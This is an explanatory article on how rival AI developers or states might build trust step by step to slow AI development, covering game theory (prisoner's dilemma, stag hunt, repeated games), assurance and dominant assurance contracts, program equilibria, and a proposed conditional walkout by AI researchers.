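# Iterated trust-building between rival AI developers or states

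## Why might two rivals both race when each would rather slow down?

Iterated trust-building lets rivals who distrust each other work towards restraint in small reciprocal steps. One side makes a modest commitment that the other can check, the other responds with its own, and both make larger commitments for as long as each keeps its word. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a version for the Cold War in 1962. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same problem. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

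Whether iterated trust-building can work depends on why the rivals race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations, and a method that addresses one may have no effect on the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In this example, two AI developers each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow down and spend time on safety or to race ahead. The table gives one developer's payoffs, in arbitrary units, under two sets of assumptions. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

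| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the rival slows down | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Two rivals deciding whether to race or slow down can face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival slows down, a developer gets 5 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way. The rival reasons identically, so both race and get 1 when both could have had 3. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each would gain 2 by breaking the promise if the other kept it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it after a story about two suspects under separate interrogation, according to Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to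 Artificial General Intelligence*.

Suppose instead that the payoff for racing alone drops to 3, perhaps because a system built in a hurry could cause a disaster that also hurts its maker, and the payoff for slowing down together rises to 4. Racing is still better if the rival races, 1 against 0, but slowing down is now better if the rival slows down, 4 against 3. The right choice therefore depends on what the developer expects. If the rival slows down with probability *q*, slowing down yields 4*q* on average, and racing yields 3*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*. These are equal at *q* = ½, so each developer does best to slow down if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

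Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, either can catch a rabbit alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag without help goes hungry. For the two rivals, both slowing down and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both prefer slowing down, but they can still end up racing, even if neither wants to cheat, because each distrusts the other or suspects that the other distrusts it.

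So two developers can race because of a bad incentive or because of mistrust. A developer that becomes certain its rival will slow down will also slow down in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it still gains more by racing, so only a change in the payoffs will help. A fine of more than 2 for racing while the other side slows down would be enough, because it would reduce the payoff of 5 to below 3. The game would then be a stag hunt, where each developer still has to believe that the other will slow down.

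The same two rivals can face a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt at once. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them was a prisoner's dilemma, assuming a sole possessor could take more from its rival than the weapons cost. Once each side could retaliate after an attack, using them was a stag hunt, because neither side wanted to attack a rival that would hold back, but a side that expected an attack did better to strike first. *GT-HarmBench (2026)*, a collection of game-theoretic scenarios about AI safety, similarly matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

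### What changes when the rivals meet again

Real developers choose whether to race or slow down each time they build a model, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Each such round is a step, and a developer defects when it benefits from the other's restraint without showing any itself. A developer considering defection has to weigh the immediate gain against what it will lose later. How much those later losses count depends on its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next step relative to this one. The factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next step. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next step counts as 2.7 now.

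The harshest way to deter defection is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Each side slows down until the other defects once, then races forever. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a defector gains 2 in the current step (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later step (1 instead of 3). Defection therefore brings no net gain if the later steps together count at least as much as the current one, which is true when the discount factor is ½ or higher.

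Tit-for-tat punishes defection less harshly than permanent retaliation does. A side slows down in the first step and then copies whatever its rival did in the step before. A developer that defects against it once and then makes peace gets 5, then 0 while it is punished, then 3 again. Compared with steady cooperation, it gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next step, so the discount factor must be at least ⅔ to deter this. The milder punishment requires more patience to work, but it lets the two sides return to cooperation. Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm, such as a routine product release that looks like a broken pledge, ends cooperation for good. False alarms cause trouble under tit-for-tat too, since two developers who both follow it strictly will take turns punishing each other until one of them leaves a defection unpunished.

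Both strategies can work only if the two sides don't know which step is the last. If they do know, neither can be punished later for defecting at that step, so both defect. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. This is called the last-step problem. When the end is unknown and the players are patient enough, a set of results known as the folk theorem shows that cooperation can last, but does not guarantee it.

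AI development may have an end of this kind. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that invest step by step until one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace people at most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. After each step, the race continues with probability *p* and otherwise ends. The threat of permanent retaliation can keep both countries restrained when *p* is close to 1 and their returns along the way are higher if both hold back than if both accelerate. If *p* is low, the threat of later punishment does little to deter either country. A government convinced that AGI is a year away has few future steps to lose, so the threat is weakest just when slowing down feels most urgent.

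Repetition can also give the prisoner's dilemma the payoff order of a stag hunt. Suppose each developer picks one of two plans at the outset: race always, or slow down until the other races and then race forever. With a discount factor of 0.6, the totals over all steps are 7.5 each if both pick the conditional plan and 2.5 each if both always race. If they pick different plans, the constant racer gets 6.5 and the conditional developer gets 1.5. The break-even point is again 50% confidence that the other side will pick the conditional plan. At a discount factor of 0.9, it falls to about 6%. Neither developer gains by racing against a conditional rival, but mistrust can still lead both to race. The more they value future payoffs, the less trust each needs to start by slowing down.

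### Which game are AI developers playing?

The usual answer is that the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, as the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts it. In that article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for pacing AI development as models grow stronger and said this was "in everyone's interest". In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, called a commercial race to the bottom "very real". He still rejected a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

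These remarks fit either game. In both columns of the table, everyone gains from slowing down together, and a company that slows down alone does worse. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a developer would do if it were sure its rivals had slowed down, which the remarks don't cover. The labs' reported wishes also fit both games. Nolan wrote that they want outside guidance that can verify a slowdown, which would address mistrust, and that can hold every company to the same rules, which would address a bad incentive.

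In the formal models, whether rivals race depends on how the danger of racing compares with the prize. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to win, while a country that holds back as its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below ½. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*. Racing alone therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected prize. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if the prizes are 10 and 2 and a country that holds back wins a quarter of the time, the gain is 2, so a shared loss of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared loss of 3 produces a stag hunt. A decisive lead would widen the gap between *A* and *B* and push the game back towards the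 prisoner's dilemma.

The LessWrong post argues that the danger is already large enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In its model, both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If someone does, either the builder keeps control and collects a prize, or control fails and both sides suffer a catastrophe. The game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the size of the prize and *D* the size of the catastrophe. That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, and the author takes this as an answer to those who justify racing by the fear of coming second.

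Even in a stag hunt, rivals may need a lot of trust in each other to hold back. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. At an 11% chance of catastrophe, the game has just changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, but holding back is the better choice for each side only if it is about 90% sure the other will do the same. Racing is therefore nearly as hard to escape as in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the required confidence falls to 44%. Greater fear of losing doesn't change which game the rivals are in, but it raises the confidence they need, from 44% to 71% if losing is five times as bad.

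One commenter on the post questioned the size of the prize, arguing that fast progress to superintelligence might let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks that way may accept a good deal of risk. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't think in those terms, but conceded that heads of AI companies very well might.

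In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed at every moment rather than once. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they study is for both to race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research without government enforcement. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Patience and faster safety research favour pacing. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can conceal its newest system can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The firms in this model care about disaster only as lost profit, so any concern for the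 rest of the world would make pacing easier to sustain.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They think its defenders underrate the risks of moving fast, may overrate the reward, and forget that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race.

This assumes that both sides would rather slow down together than race together, and some might not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, two players who both play unsafe earn 2 each per round and two who both play safe earn 1 each, an arrangement known as deadlock. Only the risk of ruin, which builds up over the whole race, can reverse this ranking. Two safe players can expect 59 each in total, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so joint safety is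 better once the chance of ruin exceeds about 13%. A player who thinks the risk is lower than that would rather both sides race, and so has no reason to want a deal.

Disagreement about the danger can prevent a bargain that one of two rivals wants. Suppose one developer sees a stag hunt and its rival, less worried, sees a prisoner's dilemma. The rival will race whatever happens, and the worried developer, knowing this, races too. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, summarises a model in which each additional firm makes the race riskier as the firms try to outpace one another.

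The worried developer also cannot find out what it faces by asking. In both columns of the table, a developer that intends to race does better if its rival slows down (5 rather than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 rather than 1 in the stag hunt). It therefore has good reason to call for restraint, and it would use the same words as a developer that meant them.

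## What is an assurance contract, and what does an iterated trust kickstarter add?

A developer can't find out by asking whether its rival would slow down, but it can promise to slow down if the rival promises too. Economists call this an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too and is otherwise void or refunded. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way. An organiser announces a project and a threshold, say $10,000 by the end of the month, and backers pledge money towards it. If the pledges reach the threshold by the deadline, every backer has to pay. If they fall short, the backers keep their money and the project doesn't go ahead.

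An assurance contract between rival AI developers would be a pledge to slow down that binds each developer only once all the others have signed.

### Why the threshold matters

Economists designed these contracts for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. A dike that protects one house in a village also protects the others, so each villager has a reason to let the neighbours pay. Paul Samuelson concluded in 1954 that no decentralised system could settle how much of such goods to produce, because people would understate what the goods were worth to them. The economist Alex Tabarrok presents his version of the assurance contract as a challenge to that conclusion in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

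In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) imagined a town that has to raise a dike to six feet before a river floods. A townsman who works while the others work ends up with 900. If he stays at home while they work, he gets 950. If he works and they don't, the dike is too low and he loses 100 in effort. If nobody works, he gets 0. He does better at home whatever the others do, so he faces a prisoner's dilemma.

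He has a different reason for staying at home in each case. If he expects the others to stay away, he doesn't want to waste his effort, which Tabarrok calls a lack of assurance. If he expects them to turn up, he can free-ride by enjoying the dike without working on it. Even a town where nobody would free-ride could flood if none of the residents knew that about the others. Either problem can keep two AI developers racing, the first as mistrust and the second as a bad incentive.

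The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will begin only if enough people gather at the town hall. Someone who turns up alone then loses nothing, so the −100 becomes 0. But staying at home while the others build still yields 950, compared with 900 for helping. To remove that temptation too, the mayor has to announce that work will begin only if everyone agrees to help. Nobody can then benefit from the dike without working on it, and each person gets 900 if all agree and 0 otherwise.

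If an AI pledge took effect once most developers had signed, each developer would hope to be among those that hadn't. Requiring every developer to sign removes this incentive to hold out, but it also lets any developer that would rather race block the pledge.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people choose how much to give. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Each offers some money, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover the cost and otherwise returns the money. If each offers 0.5, neither gains by changing their offer, since giving less loses the light and giving more buys nothing extra. But if both offer nothing, neither gains by changing their offer then either, because buying the light alone would cost 1 for a benefit of 0.6.

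Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible people won't both end up offering nothing. Neither neighbour would offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that an offer below 0.4 will never be enough. An offer above 0.4 might be, and it costs nothing if it isn't. Once both offer more than 0.4, either would gain by covering whatever is still missing. The argument depends on each neighbour knowing what the light is worth to the other, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. But a developer usually has to guess how much its rival would give up for a slowdown.

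Promising a refund seems to attract donors. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List varied the terms of an appeal to 3,000 households for a university campaign and found that a refund policy raised giving, as Bagnoli and Lipman had predicted. Contributions also rose nearly sixfold when the appeal announced that 67% of the goal was already in hand, instead of 10%.

Developers can choose how much restraint to show, however, by delaying one model or five, and Bagnoli and Lipman showed that a single collection can fail when the amount can vary. Suppose the two neighbours could buy two lights, the first for 1 and the second for another 1.3, and each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. Both lights are worth buying. But if the neighbours put in the full 2.3 at once, at least one has given more than 1. She can take back 1 and lose only the second light, which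 is worth 0.7 to her. Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy is to collect in rounds and stop at the first shortfall. Anyone who underpays in an early round, even slightly, then loses the later lights as well. This scheme already works in steps, but it needs a collector whom everyone trusts to hold the money in each round.

### A bonus for failure

A contract that requires everyone to agree can still fail because people expect it to. If agreeing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, each townsman will stay away if he expects the others to. To solve this, Tabarrok proposed paying people who pledged if the threshold is missed. He called this a dominant assurance contract, and now also calls the payment a refund bonus.

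Suppose ten people each value a project at 15. The organiser asks each of them for 10 and needs all ten pledges. If anyone declines, those who pledged keep their 10 and receive a bonus of 2. A person who pledges therefore gains 5 if everyone else pledges and 2 if someone doesn't, while a person who declines gains nothing.

| How many of the other nine pledge | Pledging, no bonus | Pledging, with bonus | Not pledging |
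|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Eight or fewer | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the bonus, pledging is better by 5 if the others all pledge and by 2 if they don't. Game theorists call such a choice dominant because it is better whatever the others do, so it no longer matters how much the ten trust one another.

Without the bonus, trust matters a great deal. If pledging takes 1 unit of effort, it is worthwhile only for someone who thinks there is at least a 20% chance that all nine others will pledge. If the nine decide independently, that person must think each of them is about 84% likely to pledge. With the bonus, someone who makes the same effort still comes out 1 unit ahead when the contract fails.

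If the organiser has judged the ten people correctly, they all pledge and the organiser never pays the bonus. The organiser could ask each person for just under 15 and keep the difference, although Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price back down to cost.

The result is weaker if the contract needs fewer than all ten. Suppose eight pledges are enough and eight people have already pledged. A ninth gets 15 by staying out and 5 by joining, so pledging is no longer always the best choice. The contract should still succeed, because in Tabarrok's model exactly eight people pledge and two free-ride. But there are 45 possible pairs of free riders, and each of the ten would prefer to be one of the two.

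Success also depends on whether the organiser knows how much people value the project. In one of Tabarrok's cases, people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each person knows only their own, and the organiser sets the terms to maximise profit. The contract succeeds about half the time, even though the project costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that such contracts probably can't raise much money under realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who all value a project above some minimum.

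People may also pledge in the hope that the contract fails. If the price is higher than the project is worth to them, the stable outcome in Tabarrok's model is one pledge short of the threshold, and everyone who signed collects the bonus. A blogger promised to review a book if ten people sent money, and to pay them a bonus if fewer did. Nine people sent money, and the blogger lost $5 on each, though some of them had probably joined for the novelty. A developer that wanted to keep racing could likewise sign a slowdown pact for the bonus if it was confident that another developer would refuse.

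### How refund bonuses did in the laboratory

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the idea on 280 students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student knew only what the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100, and could watch contributions arrive. Two projects with different refund rules were always open at once.

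| Refund rule | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Money back | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| Money back plus 20% | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| Money back, plus 20% on first-minute contributions | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between the two bonus rules could be due to chance. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) reported different figures, about 30% success without bonuses and 50–60% with them, and a chart from Tabarrok's slides also differs from the published table. Tabarrok explained that the slides used an earlier version of the paper, that the authors added experiments during revision, and that the published numbers are definitive.

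A third or more of the projects failed even with a bonus, although every project was worth at least 469 to its group and cost 300. When students could earn the bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds to contribute and then misjudged what the others would do. Limiting the bonus to the first minute brought money in sooner and cut the organiser's average cost per project from 21 experimental dollars to 13.

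Without a bonus, projects that started slowly rarely recovered. Students who had seen little money arrive in the first minute were less likely to contribute in the second. This is hard to explain by payoffs alone, because early and late pledges count equally towards the target and both are refundable. Cason and colleagues conclude that the students took early contributions as a sign of others' willingness to cooperate, and responded in kind. An iterated scheme also relies on participants answering early cooperation with their own.

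The experiment included no bad projects, so it can't show whether bonuses would help those succeed too. In a later paper, *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue that organisers with strong projects are more likely to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, and that backers can therefore treat the offer as a sign of a strong project. To offer bonuses, a slowdown pact between AI developers would need a sponsor with enough money to interest some of the richest companies in the world, and enough confidence in the pact to risk that money.

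### What happens after the trigger

Once contributions reach the threshold, the organiser can collect the money. In the Purdue experiment, students couldn't withdraw their contributions. But a pledge to slow down concerns future behaviour, which nobody can hold in escrow.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers could both sign such a pledge, but both would then break it because signing doesn't change the payoffs. A refund bonus doesn't help, since it rewards them for signing a promise they already intend to break.

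The pledge is more useful in the stag hunt, where a developer that expects the other to keep its pledge has no reason to break its own. But in either game, a developer may still be the only one to comply, because an unenforced assurance contract protects it only from being the sole signatory.

In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok argued that dominant assurance contracts might fund bridges, harbours and canals, but conceded that fleets and armies may require different institutions.

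### Promises that enforce themselves

In theory, rivals can cooperate without an enforcer if each can read the other's decision rule. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both developers submit the same program, which slows down if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. The programs match, so both developers slow down and get 3. If one developer submits anything else, its rival's program races, and the developer that switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so they cooperate even though they play only once and can't punish each other later.

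Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others did their worst. Two programs that always race, regardless of each other's code, are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the cooperative program.

Promises in ordinary language are less exact. If two rival developers each promise to slow down if the other does, they both keep their word whether they both slow down or both race. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) presents a model of conditional commitments that avoids this circularity. For two players, its result is as broad as Tennenholtz's, and the players remain free to play the game without committing to anything.

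Tennenholtz's programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so two programs written to cooperate will defect against each other if they differ by a single character. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, and so treat any two opponents that act alike the same way.

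AI developers and governments mostly can't make commitments like these. A program contains the whole rule that will make the decision, and in Tennenholtz's game nobody can change the program after submitting it. A company can publish a safety policy, but its directors can rewrite the policy, and a rival can't read the discussions that will settle whether to launch a model. Two companies could sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, if the law let competitors agree on how fast to develop their products. No court could force either of two great powers to stop. When an AI company pledges to pause if others do, it makes a conditional commitment that neither a fixed program nor a court enforces.

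### The iterated trust kickstarter

If nobody can enforce a large promise, the two sides can start with one so small that they could bear to see it broken. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a way to do this that combines two ideas. In an iterated kickstarter, people pay in instalments as they see the project progress or, where no law backs the contract, as they see each other pay. In a trust kickstarter, people contribute goodwill, respect or effort instead of money, which they may hesitate to put into a relationship if they doubt that the other person will do the same. In an iterated trust kickstarter, each side extends a little trust, then extends more if the other does the same.

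The problem the post addresses comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and deterrence. Two partners would both profit from a venture, but either could run off with the other's share, and no government would stop them. The post proposes replacing a single million-dollar payment with a long series of small ones.

Most of the post is about people who have fallen out. In the simplest case, Alice and Bob have been unpleasant to each other for months, and each would apologise if the other did, so they need only agree that both will. Henry and Joe, a manager and his employee, are harder to reconcile. Joe misses deadlines, and Henry shouts at him and watches everything he does. If they had just stopped trying, one agreement to try again might be enough. But if Joe is bad at managing his time and Henry is bad at managing his temper, one of them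 will break the agreement within a week, however sincerely he made it. The post suggests that they plan for several weeks or months, allow for some lapses, decide in advance how to respond to them, and agree on a way to call off the plan. The same approach is meant to help a married couple who have hurt each other over several years. Each partner gradually puts more back into the marriage, without having to trust the other fully at the start.

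Henry doubts Joe's ability as well as his goodwill, and rival developers could doubt each other in the same way. A chief executive might make a pledge sincerely but fail to stop a research team from breaking it. An honest failure like this would end a scheme that treats every lapse as a betrayal, but forgiving every lapse would encourage a rival to cheat and call it a mistake.

The evidence for the method is thin. The author had never completed it with anyone and couldn't vouch for it, but saw it as a formal version of something people often do by instinct. In a reply to a comment, the author reported some success with it in difficult conversations where both people already cared enough to try something unusual.

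One commenter thought that a promised apology can't replace a real one, because a person who feels wronged wants to see that the other understands what went wrong, and a promised apology doesn't show that. The author largely agreed. Rival developers have a similar problem, since a company that carries out the exact step it agreed to may have shown little more than that it can follow instructions.

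Another commenter worried that explaining the method could spoil the attempt. The author admitted that people find such explanations most annoying when they aren't invested in the conversation, which is also when the method would be most useful. The post's solution is to make the idea familiar beforehand, so one person can offer in a single sentence to take part and lose almost nothing if the other declines. In a third exchange, the author corrected the payoffs in the money example, which had given neither partner a reason to cheat.

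Henry and Joe have advantages that rival developers lack. They see each other every day, and each is better off if the other does well. An AI company can hide its work from a competitor and may profit from that competitor's delay.

### The same idea as a protocol for rivals

Stripped of its personal examples, the method has five parts. The illustration here is two developers that might each postpone training a new model.

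1. **First step.** Both developers agree to postpone their next large training run by two weeks. They write down what would count as breaking the agreement, and what each will do next if both keep it.
2. **Check.** An outside assessor looks at each company's computing records and tells the other whether the run has started.
3. **Reply.** If both have waited, each confirms that it will go on. If one started early because of an honest mistake, it explains the mistake and makes up the lost time. If it simply cheated, the other developer starts its own run.
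4. **Next step.** They agree on a longer delay, or on one that covers more of their work.
5. **Exit.** Either side can leave between steps by giving notice, and the other is then free to resume.

Charles Osgood's Cold War plan, GRIT, differs from an iterated trust kickstarter mainly in that one side starts by making a small concession without waiting for an agreement, then invites the other to reciprocate.

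If one developer cheats in the first round, the other loses two weeks. That loss is the stake, the most a side can lose in one step if the other cheats. Keeping the stake small partly replaces an enforcer. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cheater still gains something in that round, so the scheme also depends on how much each developer values later rounds.

With more than two rivals, each step can be a small assurance contract. No developer has to start its delay until all have signed, and they move on to a longer delay only if all have complied. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example, neighbours buy streetlights in much the same way, except that a collector holds their money.

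### A conditional walkout by AI researchers

In May 2026 an online proposal applied the threshold to individual researchers. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough of their peers across the companies made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company under labels such as "Org. A". The author had in mind the biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The author couldn't lead the project and invited others to take it on, starting with a survey of which terms researchers might accept.

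The threshold means a researcher doesn't have to walk out alone, giving up her salary without slowing anything down. Many of her colleagues may share her concern, as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter suggested two months later, but signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than stopping work for months.

However, the refund is incomplete, because a researcher could lose her job if her employer found out that she had pledged, even if the walkout never happened. The website would have to confirm that each person worked at one of the companies, and the author knew of no risk-free way to do so. Foreign staff have more to lose, since someone on an American H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. In Tabarrok's town, the effort of a short walk was enough to make pessimism self-fulfilling, whereas people who pledge here could lose their careers, and the proposal offers no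 bonus to offset that risk.

Free riding returns too, because the walkout would begin without everyone taking part. A researcher who wants AI development to slow down might prefer that the others stop while she keeps her job. The author also wanted to let people withdraw a pledge if their circumstances changed. Some might withdraw as the count neared the threshold and the risk to their jobs became real.

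Nothing would bind the pledgers once the walkout began. A researcher might notice which of her colleagues had stopped, but she couldn't directly check whether people at a company on another continent had stopped too. For a joint action to succeed, people have to trust the institution that calls for it and know that others trust it too, according to a passage from the book *Inadequate Equilibria* that opens *Kickstarter for Coordinated Action*, another series on LessWrong. A new volunteer-run website would start with little of that trust, and some Chinese and American researchers might be wary of each other as well as of the site.

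The companies might also carry on without the people who left. One commenter argued that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter also estimated that less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The author thought that a walkout would still slow things down, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to make a major difference. The author also thought that even a pledge that never took effect would be useful evidence for governments that they can't rely on the industry to regulate itself.

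The researchers could instead proceed in steps. They might stop work for a day, count how many had really stopped, and go on to a week and then a month only if enough people stopped each time. Each person would risk less at first and would learn how many others kept their word. But a one-day stoppage would barely slow AI development, and it would show employers whom to replace before the longer one began.

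## Does splitting a large exchange into small steps remove the reason to cheat?

*Iterated Trust Kickstarters* claims that splitting an exchange into small steps turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If that is right, small steps remove the reason to cheat, and mistrust is the only remaining obstacle to cooperation.

In the post's example, two business partners can each pay in $1 million, and there are no courts. If both pay, each gets the money back plus $500,000. If only one pays, the other can steal the money. A partner who expects the other to pay would gain $500,000 by paying and $1 million by stealing. A partner who expects the other not to pay would lose $1 million by paying and nothing by staying out. Not paying is better in both cases, so neither partner pays.

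The post's solution is to put in $10 at a time, over 100,000 steps. A cheater then gets "a measly $10" and gives up half a million dollars. But that comparison depends on when the profit arrives and how much a cheater can take, which the example leaves open. The answers below assume that each partner knows the other's payoffs and doesn't doubt the other's motives.

### If each step pays out at once

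Suppose each $10 earns its $5 profit immediately. If both partners pay, each gains $5. If one cheats, the cheater gains $10 and the other loses $10. These are the original payoffs divided by 100,000, so each step is a small prisoner's dilemma. Only the loss of later profits can deter a cheater.

When both sides know which step is last, that deterrent fails because of the last-step problem. At step 100,000, paying brings $5 and cheating brings $10, so both cheat. Since both expect this, neither has a reason to pay at the step before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first step, so nobody ever pays. Dividing the money into a million steps would lengthen this reasoning but not change the result.

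The argument is valid, but its assumptions about the partners are demanding. Each has to care about $5 at the end of an exchange worth $500,000. Each also has to be sure that the other cares, that the other is sure of this too, and so on through 100,000 layers.

Martin and Schlag (2017), in *Finite Horizon Holdup and How to Cross the River*, ask what happens if people ignore very small gains. Their example is a passenger deciding when to pay a ferryman if no court will enforce the bargain. They show that the two can complete the crossing, even when both know when the exchange will end, if they split it into enough small rounds of service and payment.

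The same idea works for the two partners. If each plans to pay until the other cheats, either can gain at most $5 by abandoning the plan, at the last step, compared with $500,000 in the single exchange. A partner who wouldn't bother to cheat for $5 therefore has no reason to cheat at all. Martin and Schlag's *Split it up to Create Incentives*, a later version of the work, also allows for people who care about the others as long as nobody has broken the arrangement. The result depends on the last step mattering as little as the rest, but the final lead in a race to AGI might matter more.

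If the partners don't know which step is the last, the outcome depends on the discount factor, δ. Under permanent retaliation, paying is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, or 5/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 10 once. Paying is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. With steps of $1 million, the comparison is 500,000/(1 − δ) against 1,000,000, and the threshold is still 0.5. The step size doesn't change the threshold because it scales the profit and the theft equally.

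The end also has to stay uncertain. If both partners know that, from some date on, each step will have less than an even chance of being followed by another, they will cheat from that date on. The date then acts as a known end, and cooperation unravels backward from it. Two AI developers who agreed that their race would be almost over by a certain year could have this problem well before that year.

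If the discount factor is high enough, repetition turns the partners' choice of a long-term plan into a stag hunt, as it did for the two AI developers. Each partner can cheat from the start or follow a conditional plan of paying until the other cheats. If the other partner follows the conditional plan with probability *q* and otherwise cheats from the start, the conditional plan is worth 5*q*/(1 − δ) − 10(1 − *q*), and cheating from the start is worth 10*q*. The two plans are worth the same when *q* = 2(1 − δ).

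| Discount factor | Confidence needed that the other will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

So the post is right about this version of the exchange if the partners are patient and don't know when it will end. But the stag hunt comes from repetition, so a series of $1 million exchanges with the same discount factor would also produce one.

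Small steps can help by raising the discount factor, because they usually happen closer together. Suppose the partners would otherwise exchange $1 million once a year, and each values a dollar next year at 40 cents today, mostly because the business may not survive. This discount factor of 0.4 is too low, so both cheat. If they instead exchange a twelfth as much every month, a cheater starts losing profits after a month rather than a year. The discount factor from one month to the next is about 0.93, and 15% confidence is enough.

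But the other partner has to notice the theft within the month. If noticing takes a year, the cheater can steal twelve times, and the monthly steps have achieved nothing.

### If the profit comes only at the end

Now suppose the partners are building something that earns nothing until they finish it, when each gets back $1 million plus the $500,000 profit. A cheater can take the $10 the other partner has just put in, but the earlier money is safe and returns to its owners if the project stops.

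At the last step, cheating brings $10 and paying brings $500,000. Neither partner wants to cheat if the other will pay, so cooperation doesn't unravel from the end. The comparison is the same at every earlier step. The post's description fits this case, where splitting turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each partner would still stay out if certain that the other would cheat. But paying risks only $10 for a chance at $500,000, so a partner does better to pay even if they think there is only a 0.002% chance that the other will see the project through.

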